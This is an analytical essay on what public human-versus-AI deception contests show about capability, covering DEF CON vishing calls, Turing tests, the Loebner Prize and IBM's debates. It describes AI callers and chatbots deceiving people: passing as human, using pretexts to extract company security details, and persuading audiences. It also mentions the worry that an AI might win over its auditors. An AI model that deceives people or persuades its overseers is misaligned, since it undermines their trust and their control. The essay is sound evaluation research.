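# What live human versus AI deception contests can and cannot reveal about capability

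## What these contests are and how they are run

In a live deception contest, contestants try to fool or persuade people, or to get information out of them, and someone then declares a winner. One of the best known takes place each summer at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. A contestant sits in a soundproof booth and has 22 minutes to phone a large company and talk its employees into revealing details of its security. An audience of about 300 listens over loudspeakers. Wintermeyer, who wrote an eyewitness report on the August 2025 contest called *Vishing*, found a queue already formed at 6:30 a.m. for a 9 a.m. start.

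These contests are public matches with a declared winner, run at least partly for an audience. Some of the contestants are computer programs, and people draw conclusions about what artificial intelligence (AI) can do from the programs' wins and losses against people. Most matches take one of three forms. In an imitation contest, a program tries to pass for a human in conversation. In an extraction contest, a caller with a false story tries to get information out of strangers. In a debate, two speakers or teams compete for an audience's approval. A debater can win without saying anything false, so a debate tests persuasion and only sometimes deception, but it is included here because it is staged in the same way as the others.

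### Imitation contests

In 1950, the British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the imitation game, now better known as the Turing test. A judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, without seeing either, and then decides which is the person. Both try to convince the judge that they are human. If judges cannot reliably pick out the person, the machine passes.

A judge in these contests is someone who knows that a contest is taking place and who rates or identifies the contestants. The person who competes against the machine is a confederate. *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (Shieber, 1994) uses that word for the people who typed from a back room at the first Loebner Prize, a competition for conversation programs that began in Boston in 1991. A confederate must be recognisably human, through a keyboard, to a stranger who is looking for signs of a machine.

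In a two-party version of the contest, the judge talks to a single contestant and answers "human" or "machine". Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, used Turing's three-party version and gave two reasons for thinking it is harder for the machine. The judge can compare the program with a real person instead of with a mental picture of how people talk. The judge also knows that exactly one of the two is human, whereas a judge in the two-party version can go wrong by calling everyone human.

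In their set-up, the judge had both conversations open on a split screen for five minutes, then gave a verdict, a confidence level and a reason. The programs' replies were briefly delayed, depending on the length of the messages, presumably because an instant answer would have revealed which participant was the machine.

Most programs in recent imitation contests are large language models, which produce text in response to written instructions called a prompt. Jones and Bergen tested three models with a bare prompt. In it, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and should convince the judge that it was human, and they added some background such as recent news. In other games, two of the three, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B, played with a persona prompt, which added instructions to speak as a young introvert who knows internet culture and writes in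 slang. Jones and Bergen chose this prompt after trying five prompts on seven models. The same model can play much better or worse with different instructions, so the contestant is the model together with its prompt.

### Extraction contests

Phishing is fraud by a message that appears to come from someone the victim trusts. Vishing is phishing by phone. The attacker calls and tells a false story, called a pretext, to get information or actions out of whoever answers. Wintermeyer heard one caller pose as the assistant manager of a fast-food branch that had run out of cheese. The caller quoted a branch number, as the chain's real staff do.

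The Christian Science Monitor reported that Hadnagy, a security consultant who then organised DEF CON's phone contest, had run it every year since 2010, and OneSource's *What DEF CON 34's social engineering challenge revealed* describes the calls of August 2026. Teams have one to three members, according to the organisers' notice, DEF CON's *SEC Vishing Competition*. Each team receives the name of a real company weeks ahead and searches public sources for useful details such as telephone numbers, internal jargon and photographs of staff badges. Stephanie Carruthers, who runs the contest with JC Carruthers, said in an interview for the privacy company DeleteMe that teams work with coaches and spend hundreds of hours on this research.

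On the day, a referee controls the telephone line and the team calls as many numbers as time allows. The team earns points for finding out which web browser and antivirus program the employee uses, whether there are guards and cameras, what the badges look like, and how the company disposes of its waste. It also earns points for getting the employee to open a web page. In a real attack the page could install malicious software, but here it shows a joke error message. A jury of three keeps score, wearing headphones because the audience cheers. The jury also gives points for the quality of the research and for a costume that suits the pretext, such as a pilot's uniform for a call to an airline.

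The target is the person a contestant tries to deceive or persuade. In an imitation contest, the target is the judge, who knows it is a contest. In an extraction contest, the target is not the judge but the employee who answers the telephone, who does not know there is a contest. McKay explains in *DEF CON’s ‘vishing’ competition shows off social engineering tricks* that the organisers do not warn the companies because a warning might affect the result. They also do not tell the companies afterwards, to protect the employees who answered. In return, they forbid contestants to frighten anyone, pose as police, ask for passwords or call private mobile phones.

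Rules vary between events, so the same call could earn different scores. The Canadian conference Hackfest (2025) gives each contestant 25 minutes and stops the clock for up to five minutes while the caller is on hold or waiting for an answer. Contestants earn half a point for each objective, or "flag", in their written report and a full point for each one they obtain by telephone. The Daily Dot reported that an earlier DEF CON contest gave more points for flags involving more sensitive information.

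AI systems have recently begun competing. In 2024 the two Carrutherses themselves competed from the booth against an AI caller. IBM's *John Henry vs. the chatbot* names the match after the folk hero who raced a steam drill. In 2025 DEF CON added a contest with no human on the calling side. Software transcribed the target's speech, a language model wrote the reply and a synthetic voice spoke it. The jury that year also had human callers pretend to be automated systems and introduce themselves that way at the start of the call.

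### Debates

The best-known debates between people and machines involved Project Debater, a system IBM developed over about seven years. At its first public appearance, in San Francisco in 2018, it debated Noa Ovadia, a former Israeli national debate champion, and argued that governments should subsidise space exploration. Each side had four minutes to open, four to rebut and two to sum up, according to IBM Research's *AI learns the art of debate*. In 2019 the system debated another champion, Harish Natarajan, on whether to subsidise preschool. It had 15 minutes to prepare. The live audience numbered about 800, according to Scientific American's *An IBM AI Debates Humans*.

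The audience decided these matches by voting before and after the debate, and the side that gained more votes won, as Noam Slonim, one of the leaders of the IBM team, explains in an interview with Amer in *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too*. If support for a motion rose from 20 percent to 35 percent and opposition fell from 80 percent to 65, the speaker for the motion would win, although nearly two thirds of the room still disagreed. Because the method measures changes in opinion, arguing the more popular side does not guarantee a win. The people who judge the speakers are also the people the speakers are trying to persuade, so the result depends on audience members' own reports of whether they changed their minds.

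Organisers still stage debates of this kind, but they no longer always put humans on one side and machines on the other. On 18 October 2026, two teams in Beijing debated whether people still need to learn programming in the age of AI. Each team had two doctoral students and two AI agents, according to *AI辩手嘴皮子有多厉害* (北京日报 [Beijing Daily], 2026).

### How a contest differs from an experiment

A contest organiser needs a winner and, usually, an entertaining event. Fair rules are not enough for an experiment, because the researcher wants to know what caused a difference in the results.

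Suppose a human caller gets seven answers out of a pizza chain and an AI system gets five out of a telephone company. The callers may differ in skill, or the pizza chain may have less cautious staff, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. Randomly assigning targets to contestants solves this problem, because then only chance can make one group of targets more trusting or better trained than the other. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) used random assignment. Participants rated their agreement with a statement about British policy from 0 to 100, software randomly assigned each of them to a text conversation with an AI system or a human persuader, and they then rated the statement again. Contest organisers use lotteries for other purposes. Hackfest, for example, draws the order of the callers at random, but each contestant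 telephones a different company.

An experiment also needs a control group, which shows what would have happened anyway. People who answer a question twice may change their answer because they reconsidered or were careless the first time, and a vote before and after a debate credits all such changes to the speakers. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore had some participants chat with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. This is an active control, a similar conversation without any attempt to persuade, and a persuader gets credit only for change beyond what happens there. As a different kind of check, Jones and Bergen included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, among their contestants. If their judges had been unable to tell even ELIZA from a person, a modern model's success against the same judges would have meant very little.

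Researchers increasingly register their plans in advance. Before collecting data, they file a dated statement of what they expect and how they will analyse the results. Contests also normally have scoring rules before the match, but organisers rarely write down which claim about ability a given score would support. At IBM's debates, the audiences voted and also said which side had better enriched their knowledge. If a different speaker wins on each measure, anyone who chooses between the measures after seeing the results can choose the winner.

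The number of trials also matters. Two equally good callers who meet once will still produce a winner, barring a tie, and if they meet three times there is a one in four chance that the same caller wins all three. A large audience does not make up for having few trials. The 800 people who watched Natarajan and Project Debater all heard one debate, on one motion, against one opponent, so their votes are 800 measurements of a single performance. By contrast, *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) reports 100 debates between a language model and 20 experienced debaters, each assessed by five independent raters. Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games, and Hackenburg and colleagues analysed 18,978 conversations.

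Studies of this size usually give a difference in percentage points, so a rise in support from 20 to 35 percent is a difference of 15 percentage points. They also give a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that would include the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions of the study. The interval narrows as trials accumulate. For a contestant who wins half of all games, it runs from roughly 40 to 60 percent after 100 games and from 47 to 53 percent after 1,000. If the interval around a difference includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference.

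### Why people look to contests for evidence

Still, the phone contests test real employees at work who do not know they are being tested, which few experiments can do. They also let the DEF CON audience listen to vishing calls, though not record them. Wintermeyer points out that examples of such calls hardly ever become public, because the law in many places forbids recording a call without consent.

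These contests bear on fraud, a large and growing crime. The US consumer protection agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), received 3 million fraud reports in 2025, with reported losses of $15.9 billion, up from 2.6 million reports and just over $12 billion the year before. The 2025 edition of the FBI's annual internet crime report was the first to count AI-related scams separately. It listed 22,364 complaints and $893 million in losses, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026), or about 4 percent of the nearly $21 billion that victims lost to cyber-enabled crime. That share is probably too low, since victims who never noticed the AI could not report it. JC Carruthers told McKay that the danger lies in scale, because a fraudster with AI callers no longer needs a staffed call centre, and police often find such operations through their premises.

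Another motive is political. Hackenburg and colleagues note that campaigns already send billions of text messages each election cycle, and some campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly use AI to hold two-way conversations with voters. If AI can change minds better than a skilled canvasser, access to the best AI could matter more than a better argument. Hackenburg and colleagues also mention a worry from AI safety research that a system with its own aims might win over the people whose job is to audit it.

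These concerns draw on the broader claim that AI has become, or is about to become, "superhuman" at persuasion, as chess programs are at chess. Experiments now support this claim for typed conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found AI systems more persuasive than expert humans, including world-champion debaters. A public match against a named champion makes the same comparison easy for anyone to follow, which is much of the reason companies stage these matches and reporters cover them.

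## What a win is supposed to prove

How much an AI system's win in one of these matches proves depends on which ability the contest tested and how strong a claim the win is meant to support. Showing that AI can deceive people is different from showing that it does so better than people can. The word "deceive" also covers several abilities, and a system may have some without the others.

### Four abilities

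Contest reports often fail to distinguish between four abilities: passing as human, changing a belief, creating a false belief, and getting someone to act or disclose something.

To pass as human, a program only has to keep the judge from noticing that it is a program, and five minutes of chat about the weather may be enough. A program that passes has created a false belief about itself, but it may be unable to create any other. For example, an AI caller could sound so natural that a receptionist never suspects a machine, yet still learn nothing about the company's computers because the receptionist has instructions not to discuss them with anyone.

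A speaker can change people's beliefs without hiding its identity or saying anything false. The audiences at IBM's debates knew they were listening to a machine. Suppose a speaker in favour of preschool subsidies cites only accurate studies, describes them fairly and wins over a third of the room without deceiving anyone. The vote could have been the same if the speaker had invented the studies, so the vote alone doesn't show whether the speaker was honest.

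A caller can also create a false belief and gain nothing by it. An employee may believe that another branch has run out of cheese, but tell the caller to ring the regional office.

Finally, people sometimes confide in a machine that they know to be a machine. In the 1981 philosophy paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block discusses ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote to imitate a psychiatrist. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for key words and answered with a stock question. If the word was "father", it might ask what else came to mind when the user thought of their father. Block recalls that Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so she could talk to the program privately. Human callers at DEF CON in 2025 tried something similar when they introduced themselves as automated systems. Any employee who believed them and answered their questions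 was giving information to what seemed to be a machine.

A system might be good at extracting information or useless at it, whether it passes every imitation contest or fails them all.

### Three kinds of claim

The weakest claim a contest can support is that a kind of deception is possible, and one success is enough to establish it. If an AI caller has once talked an employee into naming the company's antivirus program, we know this is possible, even if the call was lucky.

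A stronger claim is that AI beats a specific group of humans. This claim requires a fair comparison, with similar targets and conditions for both sides, and a clear definition of the group. The group might be national debating champions, professional canvassers or volunteers with ten minutes' training, and an AI system's win over one of these groups doesn't show that it would beat the others.

Another claim, that AI succeeds at rate R, requires a sample of attempts on a known kind of target. If the only attempt is one successful call, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 2.5 to 100 percent.

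Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, made all three kinds of claim within a few pages. In his original game, a man and a woman answer an interrogator's typed questions. The man tries to mislead the interrogator about which of them is which, and the woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing then asks whether the interrogator would go wrong as often with a machine in the man's place, which is a comparison with a definite human group. He sets aside an experiment with the computers of 1950 because his question is whether there are "imaginable computers which would do well", which is a claim about what can happen. Later he forecasts a rate, predicting that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 percent chance of identifying the machine correctly after five minutes.

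Rahimov, Zamler and Azaria (2025), in *The Turing Test is More Relevant Than Ever*, note that later writers often turned this forecast into a pass mark, although Turing did not set one. The difference matters because an interrogator who guesses at random is right half the time. If interrogators identify a machine 70 percent of the time, it has reached Turing's forecast but is still easier to spot than a perfect imitator would be.

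### Why a loss proves little

A capability is what a system can do under stated conditions when properly set up, as distinct from what it did on one occasion or what it usually does. Block similarly distinguishes a disposition, which is how a system will respond to whatever it meets, from a capacity, which it may have without using. In Block's example, an intelligent machine might act stupidly because its programmers had made it believe that acting intelligently was not in its interest. Similarly, a model trained to refuse to lie would lose a phone contest, but the loss would reflect its training in honesty and not necessarily a lack of skill.

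An AI may also lose for more mundane reasons. Its prompt may be poor, or a long pause after each of the target's sentences may ruin a call, however good the AI's words are.

Even people can lose contests at things they can plainly do. Shieber reports that three judges at the first Loebner Prize mistook a human confederate for a computer, at least one of them on the grounds that no human would know that much about Shakespeare.

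Bad luck also hides abilities that would matter outside the contest. Suppose an AI caller succeeds on one call in a hundred. In a contest with ten calls, it has about a 90 percent chance of failing every time, and if it fails, the audience will conclude that the technology does not work. A fraudster who used the same system to make 10,000 calls could expect about 100 victims.

Repeated losses can show that a system rarely succeeds, though. If a well-prepared system fails 300 times in a row against similar targets, its true success rate against them is probably below 1 percent, because a system with a 1 percent success rate would fail that many times in a row only about 5 percent of the time. No public match comes close to 300 attempts, so a public loss is weak evidence of how often the system would succeed.

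### The argument from a win to a capability

People who argue from a win to a capability rely on at least six premises, usually without stating them.

1. The scenario represents the task. What the contestants have to do is a fair sample of the activity that the claim is about.
2. The verdict reflects the contestant. The judge or target reacted to what the contestant did, and would have reacted differently to a worse one.
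3. The score tracks skill beyond luck. The same contestant would probably win again.
4. The sides compared are the ones in the claim, both the humans and the machine.
5. Nobody chose the result for its appeal. The public would have heard about the opposite result too.
6. The conditions carry over. What worked in the contest would work where the claim is supposed to hold.

If all six are true, then the win is good evidence that the AI system has the capability.

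Suppose an AI caller outscores a human team at a hacker conference, under rules that forbid both sides to ask for passwords or frighten anyone. The win would not show that AI is now better than criminals at telephone fraud, even if a newspaper drew that conclusion, because the rules excluded much of what criminals do. The AI's targets may have been people who answer anybody's questions, and luck can easily affect the result of a single match. The human team were security enthusiasts, not criminals, and the AI may have relied on research that people did for it. The newspaper might not have run the story if the AI had lost. And a system that does well against one company after weeks of preparation may do badly against a thousand strangers about whom it has no information.

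The last of these doubts, whether the conditions carry over, is easy to confuse with the doubt about whether the scenario represents the task. The scenario doubt concerns only what the contestants have to do. The conditions include everything around that task, such as the preparation, the time limit, the choice of targets and the defences a real attacker would meet. A contest could copy a real fraudulent call word for word and still take place in unusual conditions.

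A claim that something can happen needs fewer of these premises than the others. One success is enough if the target really responded to the machine, even if the success was lucky, a publicist picked it out of a hundred failures, and whoever the machine's opponent was. The same selection would invalidate a claim about a rate, because the published success rate would be 100 percent and the real one about 1 percent. Selection and luck also distort a comparison between AI and humans, as does any difference in how the two sides prepared.

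If one of the premises is false, the win is no longer a good reason to believe in the capability, though the capability may still exist. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, for example, would be evidence of AI's persuasive ability even if nobody had staged a debate against a machine.

### The imitation game and its critics

Philosophers have argued about a similar inference since 1950, though about thinking rather than deception. Turing proposed replacing the question "Can machines think?" with whether a machine could do well in the imitation game. The proposal is useful only if success in the game is a good sign of thinking.

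Turing saw that failing the imitation game would not show that a machine cannot think. A man pretending to be a machine would do badly because his slow, inaccurate arithmetic would give him away. Similarly, a machine might think so differently from a person that it lost the game. Turing called this objection "a very strong one" but replied that it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play well. In his argument, passing is a sufficient condition for thinking but not a necessary one.

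Block argues that passing is not sufficient for intelligence either. Two people can type only finitely many different conversations in an hour, so a huge team of programmers could in principle list every hour-long conversation in which one side always makes sense. When the judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a listed conversation that begins with that sentence and prints its second line. When the judge answers, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three lines and prints the fourth, and it continues this way until the hour is up. The machine would have a sensible reply to anything, but according to Block it would have "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers had thought of every clever remark beforehand.

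Nobody could build this machine. Even if the judge had only ten possible remarks at each turn, a conversation of fifty turns would need 10<sup>50</sup> branches, roughly the number of atoms in the Earth. Block's argument requires only that the machine be possible in principle, because he is arguing against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity for sensible conversation. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. Anyone who learned of the method would stop admiring his chess. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that the evidence for this is in its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes.

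In *Subcognition and the Limits of the Turing Test*, French (1990) agreed with Turing that a machine that passed would be intelligent, but thought the test nearly useless. French imagines an island where the only flying animals are seagulls. Two philosophers there cannot define flight, so they agree to certify a machine as able to fly only if they cannot tell it from a seagull on a radar screen. Helicopters and jets fail, and so would bats and hummingbirds. French thought the Turing test was similarly a test for thinking like a human being, just as the philosophers' test was for flying like a seagull.

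French also described how an interrogator could catch any machine that had not lived a human life. The day before the test, the interrogator asks a group of people to rate made-up names from 0 to 10, such as "Flugly" as the name of a child's teddy bear and as the surname of a glamorous film star. Most people find it sweet for the bear and wrong for the star, because it half reminds them of "snugly", "cuddly" and "ugly". The interrogator then asks both contestants the same questions and picks the one whose ratings are closer to the group's average as the human. French thought the only practical way for a machine to acquire such associations was to experience the world as people do. Language models acquire many associations from human writing, and judges have since mistaken some models for people. But those judges were chatting and had no survey results to compare the answers with, so their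 verdicts do not show how a model would do against French's interrogator.

Another complaint is that the game rewards tricks. Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern, in *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, point out that a machine cannot answer "How tall are you?" or "Tell me about your parents" without dodging the question or inventing an identity. They would prefer a test in which a machine could show that it thinks without pretending to be somebody. They also object to free conversation because people are very forgiving about what they accept as a reply. In the Loebner transcripts they found puns, jokes, quotations and emotional outbursts, but hardly any straight answers.

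As an alternative, Levesque and colleagues proposed questions that left no room for evasion. One example is "The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too big ..." Changing "big" to "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. They expected that a program would have to understand the situation to do better than guessing. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that several systems based on large language models had passed 90 percent accuracy by 2019. Removing the deception had made the test easier to mark, but people could still disagree about what a high score meant.

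### Two defences of Turing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett defended the imitation game in a 1985 essay. Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a post to an online AI forum, quotes the essay's central point that Turing meant the game as a "philosophical conversation-stopper", not as a measuring instrument for psychologists. It was supposed to be so hard that even a sceptic would give in if a machine passed. Dennett thought the original, unrestricted game was strong enough for that, but weakened versions were not. Shieber (2006), in *Does the Turing Test Demonstrate Intelligence or Not?*, quotes his warning that restricting the judges' questions often leads people to overestimate existing programs drastically. Shieber also remarks that the game did not end the debate.

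Dennett's defence works well against the complaint about tricks. Block concedes that ELIZA seldom fooled people for long if they set out to explore what it could do, so a judge who may ask anything has a good chance of seeing through the tricks. But the defence does not help against the machine with the list of conversations, because Block designed that machine to handle every possible question.

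Rahimov and colleagues provide some evidence that the version of the game matters as much as Dennett thought. They gave the same language model two tests. In the simple one, each participant chatted with it for two minutes and then said whether it was human. In the stricter one, each participant talked with the model and a real person side by side for five minutes, and both humans earned a bonus if the participant identified the model. The model passed the simple test and failed the stricter one, so a report that it "passed the Turing test" would have been true only of the simple version. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the results don't show which change had the largest effect.

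*In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (Gonçalves, 2025) blames Weizenbaum for the game's reputation as a contest in trickery. Gonçalves argues that Turing wanted to know whether a machine could learn enough to hold its own in conversation, which he expected to take fifty years. Weizenbaum was instead looking for the least machinery that would make people see intelligence where there was none, and he had an answer within four years. Gonçalves also quotes a 1951 radio talk in which Turing called it "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside, to arrange a machine's education so that it automatically grew into a form planned beforehand. Gonçalves concludes that a machine qualifies for the test only if nobody has engineered it specifically to pass.

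Parts of Turing's 1950 paper do not fit this reading. In reply to the objection that perfect arithmetic would expose a machine, Turing wrote that a machine programmed for the game would deliberately make mistakes "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The witness in the paper's sample dialogue makes such a mistake when asked to add 34957 and 70764, pausing for about 30 seconds and then giving a total that is 100 too low. Turing evidently allowed some deception in the game, even if it was not the purpose.

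Gonçalves's proposed condition would also be hard to apply today. Language models learn from huge amounts of text, much as Turing hoped machines would learn, but Jones and Bergen chose their persona prompt to help the model pass. A judge who sees only the conversation cannot tell how much of the performance comes from general learning and how much from such preparation.

### What the criticisms mean for deception contests

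Most of these criticisms concern the inference from fooling people to thinking. A deception contest does not need that inference, because it tests the ability to fool people. If Block's machine phoned a company and obtained confidential information, the harm to the company would be the same as if the caller were intelligent. Levesque and colleagues object to the false identity, but in a vishing call the false identity is the pretext, and inventing a good one is part of the skill. French's interrogator is not a problem either, since employees who answer the phone do not have a survey about "Flugly" to consult.

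Parts of the old arguments still apply. Knowing how a system produces its words helps predict what it will do next. A caller that plays recorded lines may succeed with one employee but fail with another who asks something unexpected. Block's remark that the list machine displays only its programmers' intelligence also bears on who deserves credit for a successful call. If people chose the company, studied its staff and wrote the pretext, the success is partly theirs and does not show what the model could do alone.

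A contest modelled on human callers, with one conversation at a time and a fixed number of minutes, tests for deception as human con artists practise it. An AI system that was worse than they are at each call would lose, for much the same reason that a jet would fail French's seagull test. It might still do more harm than they do, because it can hold thousands of conversations at once.

The objection that holds up best is that a win depends partly on the interrogator. Block doubted that anything important about a machine could depend on how gullible its interrogators were, and his doubt applies as much to deception as to thinking. People can be misled by their own assumptions, without any skill on the other side. In a 1948 report that Gonçalves quotes, Turing had already observed that whether something seems intelligent depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing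 itself.

A program in an imitation contest can score points because of such assumptions. Five judges at the first Loebner Prize mistook the winning program for a human. Shieber explains that its announced topic, "whimsical conversation", made its nonsense look intentional. The programmer had made that clever choice before the program talked to anyone. Extraction contests have the same weakness. If an employee would tell any caller which web browser the office uses, a caller who just asks will score the point without deceiving anyone.

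## How the choice of scenario decides the result: the Loebner Prize

Joseph Weintraub won the first Loebner Prize with a whimsical program, under rules that let him choose the topic. Hugh Loebner, a New York manufacturer of theatre equipment, offered $1,500 for the best program of the year and $100,000 for the first to pass a full Turing test. A committee that included Dennett, Weizenbaum and the philosopher W. V. Quine spent almost two years working out how to run the contest. The psychologist Robert Epstein, who directed it, recalls their debates in his chapter of *Parsing the Turing Test* (Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009).

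### Boston, 8 November 1991

The committee knew that no program of the time could pass as human in an open conversation, and Epstein writes that it "took great pains to protect the computers". It added two restrictions. Each program and each human confederate would discuss a single topic, posted beside the judge's terminal. The judges had to talk as they would to any stranger, without "trickery or guile".

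The choice of judges also helped the programs. The committee advertised in newspapers for people who could type and picked ten with no expertise in computing. According to Seibel (1992), in *Turing Test, Etc*, forty people applied. At the interview, applicants typed to ELIZA on a laptop with no wires attached, and more than half said afterwards they thought it was human.

The plan was for six programs and four confederates, with about fifteen minutes for each conversation. On the day, three of the rented computers in the confederates' room failed to connect to the judges' terminals. After nearly two hours of repairs, the committee went ahead with two confederates. Shieber, who was a referee in that room, says the conversations shrank to about seven minutes. Epstein remembers the judges changing terminals every thirteen minutes or so, and the time spent changing over may explain part of the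 difference.

Each judge ranked all eight contestants from least to most human, then drew a line through the ranking to separate the supposed computers from the supposed humans. The prize went to the program with the best median rank, so one would win however bad they all were. The line had no effect on the prize, but it showed which contestants each judge had misidentified. The committee also agreed that a program would pass its version of the Turing test if the program's median rank equalled or beat a confederate's, but none did.

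Five of the ten judges took Weintraub's program for a human, more than for any other program. Two judges made that mistake about a program that discussed troubled relationships, and one about a program that posed as a seven-year-old. That makes eight errors in 60 judgments of programs, or 13 percent. The judges did no better with people. Three of them took the Shakespeare expert, Cynthia Clay, for a computer, which makes three errors in 20 judgments of humans, or 15 percent.

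The breakdown had made some of these errors almost unavoidable. The organisers had told the judges that at least two contestants were human, and now exactly two were. A judge who took Clay for a computer therefore had to mark at least one program as human. Shieber thought this might account for one or two of the eight errors. Epstein replied that the instructions could have forced the mistake in only two cases, and that two judges had ignored them and marked just one contestant as human. Shieber answered that two forced errors was his point. Without them, six errors would remain.

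About 200 people watched the conversations on large screens in the museum's auditorium. Of the 77 who handed in verdicts, only five took Weintraub's program for a human. Epstein suggests that the audience did better than the judges because they could discuss what they saw. Both groups saw the same typed words, so the program's success with the judges cannot have come from the words alone.

Shieber quotes two headlines from newspaper reports of the judges' verdicts, "Computer fools half of human panel" and "Test a breakthrough in artificial intelligence". The first was accurate. Weintraub then advertised his program as the first to pass the Turing test, and stopped after Dennett threatened to sue on the committee's behalf. The museum had also boasted of more than 130 requests for application forms, though Discover (1992) pointed out that this did not mean 130 programs.

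### Topics that excuse failure

Weintraub's entry was a version of PC Therapist, a program he already sold to people who wanted to vent. Seibel, who read the transcripts, found that it relied on thousands of stored quotations and a few rules for rewording a judge's sentence and repeating it back. When one judge demanded a direct answer for once, it replied, "You like to think I once just answer you, don't you?"

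A program that claimed to know about Burgundy wine would have failed with a reply like that, but the whimsical label excused it. Shieber calls the entry unfalsifiable because nothing it typed could count against it, while any reply that happened to make sense counted in its favour. Epstein similarly wrote that the program played a jester and that people make large allowances for jesters.

People make similar allowances for young children. Seibel describes the supposed seven-year-old answering a question about maths with "Acts are the way we make changes." One judge, Rose-Ann San Martino, thought it was "either a really obnoxious person or a really bad program". Shieber asks who could refuse a child of seven the benefit of the doubt, and one judge did accept it as human.

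The jester and the child account for six of the eight errors. The programs on Burgundy, dry martinis and small talk fooled no judge. The martini program had no information on what gin is made of, which a martini expert would be expected to know. The topic may not explain the whole difference, because Weintraub's program also imitated human typing best. The judges could see each letter appear, and the program made slips and corrected them at a believable speed. Another program did the same but typed its corrections ten times faster than anyone could. Clay's answers arrived all at once, as a computer's might.

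Kenneth Colby, who entered the program about relationships, had written PARRY twenty years earlier. It played a patient with paranoia, a role that excused its mistakes. Wilks and Catizone explain in *Human-Computer Conversation* that PARRY analysed no grammar and only compared what the user typed with about 6,000 stored patterns. It also brought up the patient's grudges against the Mafia and racecourse bookmakers. In 1972 Colby and his colleagues gave psychiatrists transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients, and the psychiatrists did no better than chance at telling them apart. They expected paranoid patients to give irrelevant answers, so PARRY's failures to understand looked like symptoms.

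Weizenbaum mocked this result by announcing his own model of a mental disorder, infantile autism. It ran on a typewriter with no computer attached and responded exactly as he said an autistic patient would, "that is, not at all". The joke is crude about autism and a little unfair to PARRY, which could sustain a conversation for dozens of turns and convinced many of its users that it was a person. But the typewriter is a good check on any scenario, because if a contestant with no ability does as well in a role as a serious entrant, the score comes from the role.

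A scenario that excuses nonsense therefore cannot show that a program can hold a conversation, because the persona explains away every failure. It can still show that a program can deceive, since the persona is part of the deception, like the pretext in a vishing call, but the evidence covers only targets who would accept the role. In Boston the organisers themselves had posted a label beside the terminal that excused the nonsense. A receptionist who answers the telephone gets no such label, so a caller who talks nonsense has to supply a reason for it.

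### Limiting the topic and limiting the task

The committee kept the conversations to one topic because computers had so little knowledge of the world. Shieber argues that this was the wrong restriction because it limited the domain (the subject, such as finance) and not the task (the thing to be done, such as withdrawing money from a bank account). A cash machine can handle withdrawals because its designers worked out in advance the few things a customer might need. A program that converses only about finance still has to cope with almost every difficulty of ordinary language. Shieber compares the restriction to asking Charles Babbage, the Victorian inventor of calculating machines, for one that multiplied only even numbers, which would have been no easier to build.

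The topics did not have clear limits. The referees agreed that judges could ask whatever they might ask a stranger in the next seat on an aeroplane, and then tried to apply this rule to the city of Washington. Questions about its zoo, or about marmosets in the zoo, were fine, but a question about marmosets in Washington seemed odd. During the contest, a judge asked Clay why people called the politician Mario Cuomo "Hamlet on the Hudson", and the referees could not decide whether this was still about Shakespeare. Clay answered "His brooding" and went back to the plays.

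The programs could not do the task the rules set, and the rules also kept the judges from showing this. After the contest, Shieber asked Weintraub how he would have exposed his own program. Weintraub suggested typing gibberish and waiting to see whether the program repeated it later. Shieber told him the rules forbade this as trickery. Weintraub then suggested asking the same question several times, which was also against the rules.

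Extraction contests limit the task. The employee can say or ask anything, but it is easy to check whether the caller got a particular fact, such as the name of the antivirus program. Shieber warns that narrow tasks can encourage shortcuts. At a series of US government-sponsored conferences where programs competed to extract information from texts, entrants gradually gave up on sophisticated language processing and spotted key words instead. That is a flaw in a test of intelligence, but it matters less in a test of deception, because a simple trick that gets the antivirus program's name out of an employee still succeeds.

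### From topics to characters, 1992 to 2019

The committee worried about programs that played the jester, and in 1992 it favoured programs with clear subjects. Only three programs competed that December, down from six. Weintraub entered his under the topic "men vs. women" and won again, using the same strategy, according to Shieber. He also won the third contest, where the topics included abortion, cooking, martial arts and a bad marriage. Education Week (1993) describes referees walking round the room to keep the judges on topic.

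In 1995 the organisers dropped the topic restrictions. Judges could now ask about anything, set traps and type gibberish, which Weintraub had said would expose his program. He still won, for the fourth time. The prize always went to the best program present, so a program could win without fooling anybody.

Loebner (2001) says in *Re: Turing Test question* that the committee resigned en masse. He says he then made the grand prize, which nobody ever won, harder to win by requiring a program to handle sound and pictures as well.

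Without a topic to rely on, programmers gave their programs a character. The 1997 winner, CONVERSE, posed as Catherine, a 26-year-old magazine editor born in Britain and living in New York. It had prepared scripts on about 80 subjects and opinions on that week's news about President Clinton. Its builders, Wilks and Catizone, say they worked from a hunch that if a program talked enough, and was interesting or demanding enough, the judge would have fewer chances to ask the questions that would expose it. CONVERSE therefore tried to end its remarks with a question. It narrowly beat an Australian program that claimed to be a 14-year-old girl stranded on a desert island and appealing for help over the internet.

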